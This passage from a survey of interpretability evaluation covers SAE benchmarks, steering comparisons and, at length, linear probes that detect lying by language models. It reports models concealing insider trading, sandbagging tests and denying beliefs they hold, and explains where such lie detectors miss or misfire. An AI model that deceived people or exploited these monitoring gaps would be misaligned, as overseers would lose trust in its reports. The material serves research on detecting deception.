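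The case against SCR is also good, though one part is open to objection. Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, so a falling score must reflect a fault in the metric. But training optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity, and sparsity encourages absorption. An SAE could therefore get worse at keeping a concept in a few latents while getting better at reconstruction, in which case the drop in SCR would be accurate. The oracle result is the better reason to distrust SCR because it does not depend on this assumption.

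Of the metrics Chanin audited, only these two and RAVEL check an SAE's directions, as the shuffled decoder showed, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma 2 2B. If both metrics were dropped, SAE designers working on other models would have to rely more on reconstruction, which SAEBench was supposed to supplement.

SAEBench's main conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR, which Karvonen and colleagues put at 30% to 40%, is unlikely to be noise, but SCR may not measure quality. Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, despite their mediocre reconstruction. However, the audit did not cover absorption, and single-latent sparse probing is too noisy to detect small differences reliably.

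The audit's training tests used only Gemma 2 2B, and its comparison of very different SAEs used one training run for each. Its main test against known answers used only one kind of artificial data and three sets of tasks. Chanin accepts that a metric could pass all his tests and still be wrong about real language models.

### How AxBench compares SAEs with other tools

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. A user who wants to control a model needs to know whether an SAE works better than asking the model in plain words. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning (further training of the model) and several simpler ways of finding a direction. The two tasks were detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it.

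The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with machine-written labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each label, a language model wrote training texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as texts without it. Each concept had 144 training examples. The test set also contained difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank for the concept of river banks.

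The simplest supervised method was *difference in means*, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Wu and colleagues also entered their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering together. They tested SAEs in two ways, using either the latent that Neuronpedia had given the label or the latent that best separated the 144 training examples.

For steering, each method made the model answer ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

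score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. One rated 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing, so a method can't score well by making the model babble about the concept. For the methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

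The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is an AUROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
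| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains small add-on matrices without changing the original weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. Prompting steered best by a wide margin, especially in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. Difference in means did better than SAEs on both tasks.

Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection seems to come from the labels. Choosing latents by examples instead of labels raised the SAEs' AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, nearly level with prompting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. If Neuronpedia labels a latent "bridges" when it responds to the colour red, the supervised methods still train on texts about bridges, so the mistake lowers only the SAE's score.

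The detection task was also rather easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. The texts evidently contained telltale words, so high scores on this task are weak evidence that a method detects a model's internal concepts.

Choosing better latents did not improve steering, and the SAE's score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes show the split between detection and steering even more clearly, as they were among the best methods for the first and among the worst for the second. Evidently, a direction can be useful for detecting a concept without being effective at making the model express it.

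The team that invented ReFT-r1 also built AxBench, so the method's scores are in-house results. Another team trained the SAEs, so the SAE scores are closer to an external test, though several of AxBench's creators had worked on competing methods. Wu and colleagues also had no SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used SAEs trained on the base model. This is common practice, but it may have put SAEs at a disadvantage.

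### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs by relying on Neuronpedia's labels. They replaced the labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each post and each latent, find the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
2. Treat the latent as a detector of a tag, such as "baseball", that flags any post where this share is above a threshold. Score it by how many of its flags are correct and how many of the tagged posts it finds.
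3. Drop tags with too few posts, and latents that a separate measure predicts will steer badly.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag in each forum.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested these pairs in Gemma 2 9B using AxBench's scoring. They used 11 forums and two layers, and held out four of the forums and one of the layers when tuning their procedure. In several forums, SAE steering roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score for the same model, which was about 0.6. SAEs had scored below 0.2 in AxBench.

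In one example of successful steering, the model answered with an "alcohol" latent turned up. It correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then warned the user to drink responsibly. The judge rated the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.

Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got scores about as low as those AxBench had reported. This independently replicates AxBench's result for SAEs, so a fault in the original experiment is unlikely to explain the low scores.

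### What the rebuttal changes

In AxBench, each method has to produce a given concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen search all the latents and tags for the pairs that fit best. Their search is a good way to find out whether an SAE contains latents that do what their labels describe. It doesn't show how an SAE would do on a concept the user chose, which may have no good latent.

AxBench's own results suggest that this difference matters a lot. Choosing the best latent for a fixed concept did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose the concept, and their scores were several times higher. Their chosen latents steered better than random ones even when both groups had Neuronpedia's labels instead of the new ones.

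They also changed other things, including the layers and how they applied the steering, so the choice of concepts may not explain the whole gain. Steering strength probably explains little of it. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all concepts, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own tags. Prompting scored clearly higher on the new tags than on the old labels, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that prompting still outperformed the SAEs. A fairer test would run every method on all the common tags, whether or not an SAE latent fits them.

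The rebuttal does give good evidence for the narrower claim that turning up a selected latent, such as the one for "baseball", usually makes the model write about that concept. On the concept rating alone, the selected latents came close to prompting, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage that is less useful in a product than in research.

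The paper goes too far in suggesting that successful steering confirms a latent's true label, since the model may not use the latent the same way without steering. The result also may not transfer, since the paper's attempts to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs did not work well.

They also found mistakes by AxBench's judge. In one answer, a latent labelled as ornithology led the model to describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird whose parents were thrushes. The judge gave it 0 for the concept, which made the overall score 0. Such mistakes could lower the scores of any method. In a small trial, students gave some answers higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence of bias.

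The rebuttal does not overturn AxBench's finding that prompting is the better way to make these models write about a given concept, but it shows that AxBench's average score for SAEs is a poor guide to how well their best latents perform. Researchers can find a few latents with dependable effects in Gemma 2 9B if they have labelled data to identify them.

### Christopher Potts on the dispute

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, thinks the field committed to SAEs too early, before anyone had systematically compared them with the alternatives. His main example is Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of a Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers had amplified a latent for it. The demonstration persuaded many people that SAEs were the way forward, but it did not include a comparison with simply prompting the model. Potts thinks the later turn against SAEs was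 just as hasty, because people took evidence that one tool had limits to mean that the whole field was useless.

The dispute is partly about whether interpretability should have benchmarks yet. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that the field is still working out its goals and needs to explore without fixed metrics. Potts has some sympathy with this and accepts that benchmarks can tempt people to refine old ideas. But he argues that without benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they produce, while people with unfashionable ideas have no way to show that those ideas have merit. He adds that his team built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so a large laboratory could easily make new benchmarks as its questions change.

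That is a reasonable answer to the worry about rigid metrics, but Chanin's audit shows that benchmarks themselves need testing, which takes more work. Potts is also an interested party, since he helped develop distributed alignment search, the method that generally did best in MIB's causal variable track.

Like Arad and colleagues, he warns that such methods, if flexible enough, can find structure that means nothing. He recommends comparing the results with those from random networks and also testing them on new kinds of cases, where structure found in random networks tends to fail. He concedes that a researcher who trains a method on every relevant example has the best chance of finding the right structure, but has no new cases left to test it on.

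## Testing lie detectors on kinds of lying they were not trained on

Potts's advice to test on new kinds of cases applies especially to lie detectors. Developers most want to detect the lies a capable model would tell to hide a dangerous goal, but nobody has a collection of such lies to train a detector on. Researchers therefore train probes on lies that are easy to produce, usually by telling a model to lie, and must then test whether the probes work on other kinds of lies.

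### Training a probe on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set out a widely copied recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its steps:

1. Collect simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert each statement twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
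3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the text stops before the words that make it true or false.
4. Fit a linear probe that uses the remaining activations to tell which instruction came first.

To score a new reply, the researcher averages the probe's output over the reply's tokens. Because the training text is the same under both instructions, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changes the activations. The training data contain no examples of a model choosing to lie.

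The early results were very good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. They also reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had collected or built the test datasets themselves.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

To compute a lie detector's AUROC, researchers pair every lie with every honest reply and find the fraction of pairs in which the lie scores higher. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank honest replies above lies.

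A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it flags a reply. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies, of which 1% are lies, and the probe catches half the lies but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies. It flags 50 of the 100 lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest replies, so about two thirds of its alarms are false.

The AUROC of this probe could still be 0.95. If the scores of lies and honest replies both follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching half the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate means the two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(2.33/√2) ≈ 0.95, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

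Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the scores within each calibration reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of those averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies, which gave long replies more weight. When they followed the paper's description, the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset fell to 73.2%. The AUROC does not use a threshold, so the mistake would not have affected it.

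### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie in this benchmark as a statement that the model believes to be false, where the model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

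Two of the seven datasets use models that researchers trained to lie. The table describes the other five and gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The benchmark's own probe uses layer 20 and was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Al Zami and colleagues trained the other probe in the same way on layer 40, the middle layer.

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
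| Convincing game | Claiming the opposite of the model's usual self-description | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Misjudging a statement, when told to deceive, that the model otherwise judges correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Giving a user with harmful aims a different answer from the one the model gives in neutral conditions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
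| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying knowledge of an answer that the model has shown it knows | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The layer-20 probe did well on the three datasets whose prompts encourage lying and badly on the other two. Moving to layer 40 fixed the poor result for denied knowledge but made the result for insider trading much worse. A team that tested only one of these datasets could have reported either layer as a success, depending on which dataset it chose.

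The benchmark sets its threshold so that a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the balanced accuracy of instruction-trained probes (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged) was close to chance on most datasets. The layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies about knowledge, despite its AUROC of 0.94. It generally scored those lies higher than the honest replies in the same dataset, but every lie scored below the threshold, which was set on other text.

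Setting a separate threshold for each dataset did not solve the problem. Al Zami and colleagues set each threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of that dataset's honest answers. The best of six detectors, on the model where it performed best, caught 47% of the lies, which is slightly worse than the invented probe that raised 99 false alarms.

In the benchmark's tests, having a language model judge the transcripts worked best overall, but this method could not detect false denials of knowledge, because nothing in the transcript shows what the tested model knows.

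### A probe that reads the wording

The score of 0.12 on denied knowledge looks puzzling, since a useless probe should score about 0.5. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found similar scores, mostly between 0.12 and 0.16, on a different model, Mistral Small 24B. They conclude that models represent a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the reverse of an ordinary fabrication.

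A simpler explanation may be that the probe happens to give low scores to answers like "I do not know". For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing something, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that flagging every denial, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Ranking denials last would give 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. A probe that gave denials low scores would therefore score close to 0.12, whatever the model represents about lying.

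To remove this effect, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe scored 0.78 on them, while 95% of random directions scored at most 0.73. Some information about the lies therefore seems to remain when the words are the same. But the lies and honest answers were replies to different questions, so the probe could be responding to the topic.

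### New kinds of lie

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used Liars' Bench to study how probes trained on one kind of lie perform on others. For each of the four models, they trained small neural networks on instructed deception, using 100 to 3,000 transcripts. No statement appeared in both the training and test sets.

Probes trained on the most data and the activations of several layers averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed deception but only 0.67 on new kinds of lie. On Llama, their AUROC fell least on the convincing game, whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. On harm-pressure choice, they scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

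With more training data of the same kind, performance on new kinds of lie stayed level up to about 560 transcripts and then fell slightly, while performance on instructed deception kept improving. This suggests that the probes learned features specific to the training lies, though the average decline was at most 0.028. A larger probe raised the AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.03 on average.

Lies that a model tells without being asked to seem even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests a detector meant for use during model training. At its working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of unprompted lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper argues that this is not strong evidence of a broken detector, because the missed lies are subtle. Subtle lies do make the test harder, but the lies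 that matter most for safety may well be subtle too.

The most optimistic results come from *Rift* (2026), which reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that deception probes also transferred between model families. *Rift* padded the honest prompts with filler so that a difference in length could not explain the result across languages. However, these are in-house results, and the lies came from role-play and a bluffing game, both of which ask the model to deceive. The probe could have transferred because it detected this request in every setting.

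### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found good evidence that some probes do respond to the instruction. Kumar put 1,000 factual questions to four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and told each model to answer either honestly or falsely. The best probe for each size had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

But the models sometimes gave the correct answer when told to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no lie. Kumar scored these examples separately. For the largest model, the probe distinguished real lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000. It distinguished correct answers given after an instruction to lie from honest answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.998. The probe evidently detected that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it lied.

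Kumar points out that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be useful for monitoring even when the deception fails. He thinks the results fit somewhat better with the idea that the probe is simply recognizing the prompt. Distinguishing the two would require lies that a model told without being instructed to lie.

### Finding out what the model believed

Correctly labelling an answer as a lie or as honest requires knowing what the model believed when it answered. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples they need. A model playing a character might adopt the character's beliefs for the length of the conversation, in which case a false answer would not be a lie.

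Further training makes this even harder to judge. Cooney and colleagues describe a model trained to say the sky is green. The model might still believe the sky is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. The researchers reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

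Checking beliefs is also partly circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a tester must already have some way of detecting the lie. A benchmark with well-checked labels may therefore leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

Cooney and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by training 13 models that reveal a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One was trained to believe that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The researchers discarded replies whose reasoning did not clearly show the relevant belief. On new tasks, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one underlying model and 78% for the other.

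The table compares four detectors on these models and on prompted lies by the models from which these models were built. The first detector follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, a new probe by Cooney and colleagues, reads the model's activations when it answers whether it lied. The third uses patterns in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning as well as its reply.

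| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The judge had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to check the beliefs. The instruction-trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a smaller drop than in its balanced accuracy. The probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, but its threshold did not suit the new models.

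Bad labels probably don't explain all the failures, since the probes also failed where somebody had checked the models' beliefs. The check is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may not reflect its internal computation. All 13 models also came from two closely related Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues also gave the original, untrained models the instructions about hiding the user's gender as an ordinary prompt. The instruction-trained probe still scored close to chance, so this kind of lie was already a problem for it before the models were trained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the models caused its later decline.

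### One kind of lying or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe can do well because deception takes several forms. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the other three factors for less than 3% each.

The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for particular forms of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained with the standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

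That last figure overstates the gain a user would get. Natarajan and colleagues chose among 23 instruction pairs by their scores on the test data, so some of the gain is luck. They call the figure a ceiling and report that, on artificial data, a probe chosen in advance for a known form of deception often beat the standard one. But someone monitoring a model in ordinary use would not know which form to expect.

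Al Zami and colleagues tested more directly whether different lies have something in common. They used the five Llama datasets in the first table and a sixth made of instruction pairs. Ordinary probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on the others. Probes trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth averaged 0.85. With denied knowledge excluded from the comparison, the averages were 0.76 and 0.92.

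Training on several kinds of lie helps with a new one, so these kinds have something in common. Narrow training data seems to explain a large part of the failure on Llama, although denied knowledge remains an exception. The common element may not be lying itself, because four of the five remaining datasets use prompts that request or encourage lying.

### Repairs and who has tested them

Kumar proposes fixing the probe by varying the style of its training data. He first asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate, robot or poet. On the largest Gemma model, this reduced the ordinary probe's average AUROC to 0.485. He then added four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe scored 0.983 on the other four.

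Most of that improvement came from Kumar also moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. The added styles account for the remaining 0.062, which is still useful. Only Kumar has reported a test of this repair, and a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie.

Outside tests of broader training data have given mixed results. When Cooney and colleagues used Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data across their own collection of models, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. They did not test matching a probe to a known form of deception. The two teams were also not entirely separate, since one of Natarajan's co-authors works at the same institute as Cooney and commented on the work.

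Moustafa and colleagues added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the standard training data, separately and together. Adding all three together did not give the best result of the five training conditions on any of four Liars' Bench datasets. They added only 1,000 examples and did no significance tests, so small differences between the conditions mean little.

Replacing inserted statements with lies the model had written itself gave a more encouraging result. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, which the UK AI Security Institute had collected and labelled by belief. Average AUROC on the five Liars' Bench datasets rose from 0.778 to 0.878. This is the most independent evidence for a repair, because three different groups produced the training data, the benchmark and the experiment. However, balanced accuracy at the benchmark's threshold barely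 changed, from 0.626 to 0.630, so a monitor using that threshold would have gained almost nothing.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) proposed a fix that needs no labelled lies. A model plays a set of deceptive and honest characters, such as a spin doctor and a fact checker, and the difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction. This direction transferred better than ordinary probes on two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it from the published descriptions, tested it on the four Liars' Bench models, and then added ten characters of their own. The table gives the average AUROC when a detector is fitted on one dataset and tested on the others. The figures for the original characters are calculated from the reported differences.

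| Model | Ordinary probe | Original characters | Ten more characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The original version beat the ordinary probe only on Llama. It fell short on Mistral partly because fitting it on one dataset reversed the direction for all the others. The expanded version did better on three of the four models, but the team had designed the new characters after seeing the original fail on denied knowledge. On Llama's identically worded denials, the expanded direction scored 0.72, within the range of scores for random directions.

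Al Zami and colleagues also tested their detectors on data from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, using a procedure they had chosen in advance. Over the eight datasets they could use, the expanded direction averaged 0.705, which would have placed it 11th of 30 entries. An ordinary instruction-trained probe averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth. The expanded direction's score rose to 0.799 when the team included the models' written reasoning, so its ranking depended heavily on which text was included.

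## Carrying findings to other models and training runs

Al Zami and colleagues computed a separate lie-detection direction for each of four models, so they were testing their method for finding a direction. Researchers can also take a direction computed on one model and apply it to another, or train the same model again and check whether the original finding holds in the new copy. Researchers may call success on any of these tests "generalisation", but the tests support different claims.

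| Test | What changes | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the method on a new model | The model, and the tool built from it | The method works on more than one model |
| Moving the finished tool | The model, while the tool is only translated | The two models' activations correspond where the tool operates |
| Retraining the same model with a new seed | The random numbers used in training | The finding comes from the model's design and data, not from one lucky run |

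Jacopin reran earlier rhyme experiments on new models. Tests on retrained versions of the same model are the rarest, because few developers release more than one training run of a model.

### What counts as the same part

After retraining, a researcher has to decide which part of the new network to compare with the old one. Names don't help. Exchanging two attention heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged, so head 2 in one training run has no special connection to head 2 in another. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence to look for instead:

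- *Functional*: parts of both models do the same job.
- *Developmental*: the parts appear at a similar point in training.
- *Positional*: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Relational*: they connect to other parts in a similar way.
- *Configurational*: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and other kinds of correspondence as additional evidence. He considers the attention heads that complete repeated patterns a promising case, because earlier studies found that they correspond in function, timing, relative depth and relation to other heads.

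Trott's own experiment looked at heads that attend to the previous token. Several sizes of the Pythia models have nine released training runs, each with a different seed. He used four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ran every model on ten short stories at 16 points in its training. At each point he recorded the largest average share of attention that any head gave to the previous token.

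This share rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of all four sizes. The training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all the models. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

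The shared timing is good evidence of developmental correspondence, though the checkpoints around the rise were about a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing would be hard to see. Trott also reports average correlations of 0.99 between the curves of models of the same size and 0.95 between those of different sizes. These figures are weaker evidence, since any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly. He measured only where the heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

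One objection is that if automated tools can map each new model with little effort, nobody needs to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting maps agree and differ. This is a practical problem even when comparing two maps of one model made with sparse autoencoders.

### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

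The latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them. Each latent has one direction in the SAE's encoder and another in its decoder. They used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity between encoder directions, then did the same for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

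Suppose latent 12 in one SAE is matched with latent 88 in the other in both pairings. It counts as shared if the similarities are 0.81 and 0.75, but not if they are 0.81 and 0.60, because 0.60 is below the 0.7 threshold. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees and is far above chance. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 entries, and the best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

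The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent.

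Both SAEs describe the same model, so a difference between them cannot be a fact about the model. The Supreme Court latent still shows that the model's activations contain information about those citations, because the latent could not respond to them otherwise, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as one of its basic concepts. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

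The 30% figure depends on the SAE, since overlap fell as the number of latents increased and rose with longer training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The older ReLU design was even more stable, but it reconstructed the activations less well at similar sparsity.

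Reseeding also revealed a fault that automated interpretability did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents' descriptions could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia, but hardly any of the latents reappeared with a new seed.

Good benchmark scores don't guarantee stable latents either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens came close to training on 500 million in reconstruction and sparse probing. But in one common SAE design, only 2% of latents matched those from the 500-million-token run by Paulo and Belrose's rule, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Even these figures may overstate stability. In two of the paper's three example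 pairs, both latents have the same number, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights, making matches more likely.

### A linear map between two models

Directions seem to transfer better between models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred three tools between 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target models.

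For each pair, the team ran both models on the same prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, about halfway or three quarters of the way through each network. It then fitted a linear map that predicts the target model's activation from the source model's activation x:

prediction = W(x − source average) + target average.

Ridge regression fits the matrix W by minimising the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of W's squared entries. The second term keeps W small in directions where the prompts provide little evidence. The prompts are unlabelled.

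The tools were a refusal direction, a sentiment probe for film reviews, and a "correctness" direction that picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions. All three come from differences between average activations. To transfer a tool, Armstrong and colleagues mapped the source activations that define it into the target's space and recomputed the difference there. Probes in general need more care. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* translates model B's activations into model A's space to apply A's probe to B, but translates A's direction into B's space to steer B.

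Armstrong and colleagues scored most of the results as recovery:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − no tool) / (effect of target's own tool − no tool).

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% with its own refusal direction added, and 42% with a direction carried over from another model or training run. The carried-over direction raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 80 for the model's own direction, so recovery is 40/80, or 50%.

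They compared the carried tools with random directions, random directions at right angles to the target's own, and random source directions sent through the same map. Such controls are essential here. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) mapped a misalignment direction across four model families and found that it changed behaviour only about as much as random directions did.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the carried sentiment probe, and the other columns give recovery. The target's own probe averaged 89.5% accuracy. ARC is the set of school science questions used in MIB, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. Negative numbers mean choosing answers with the tool worked less well than choosing them by the model's own probabilities.

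| Map fitted on | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

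Task prompts are unlabelled texts of the kind the tool works on. For the refusal direction, these are harmful and harmless requests, and 16 of each were enough to raise average refusal recovery to 102%.

### Predicting when a tool will transfer

The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map, and Armstrong and colleagues devised a *coverage score* to measure whether those prompts are suitable. They split the source tool into components a₁, a₂, … along perpendicular axes and measure how much the prompts vary along each axis, sᵢ. Ridge regression in effect keeps a share sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of each component. The score is the length of what remains divided by the original length:

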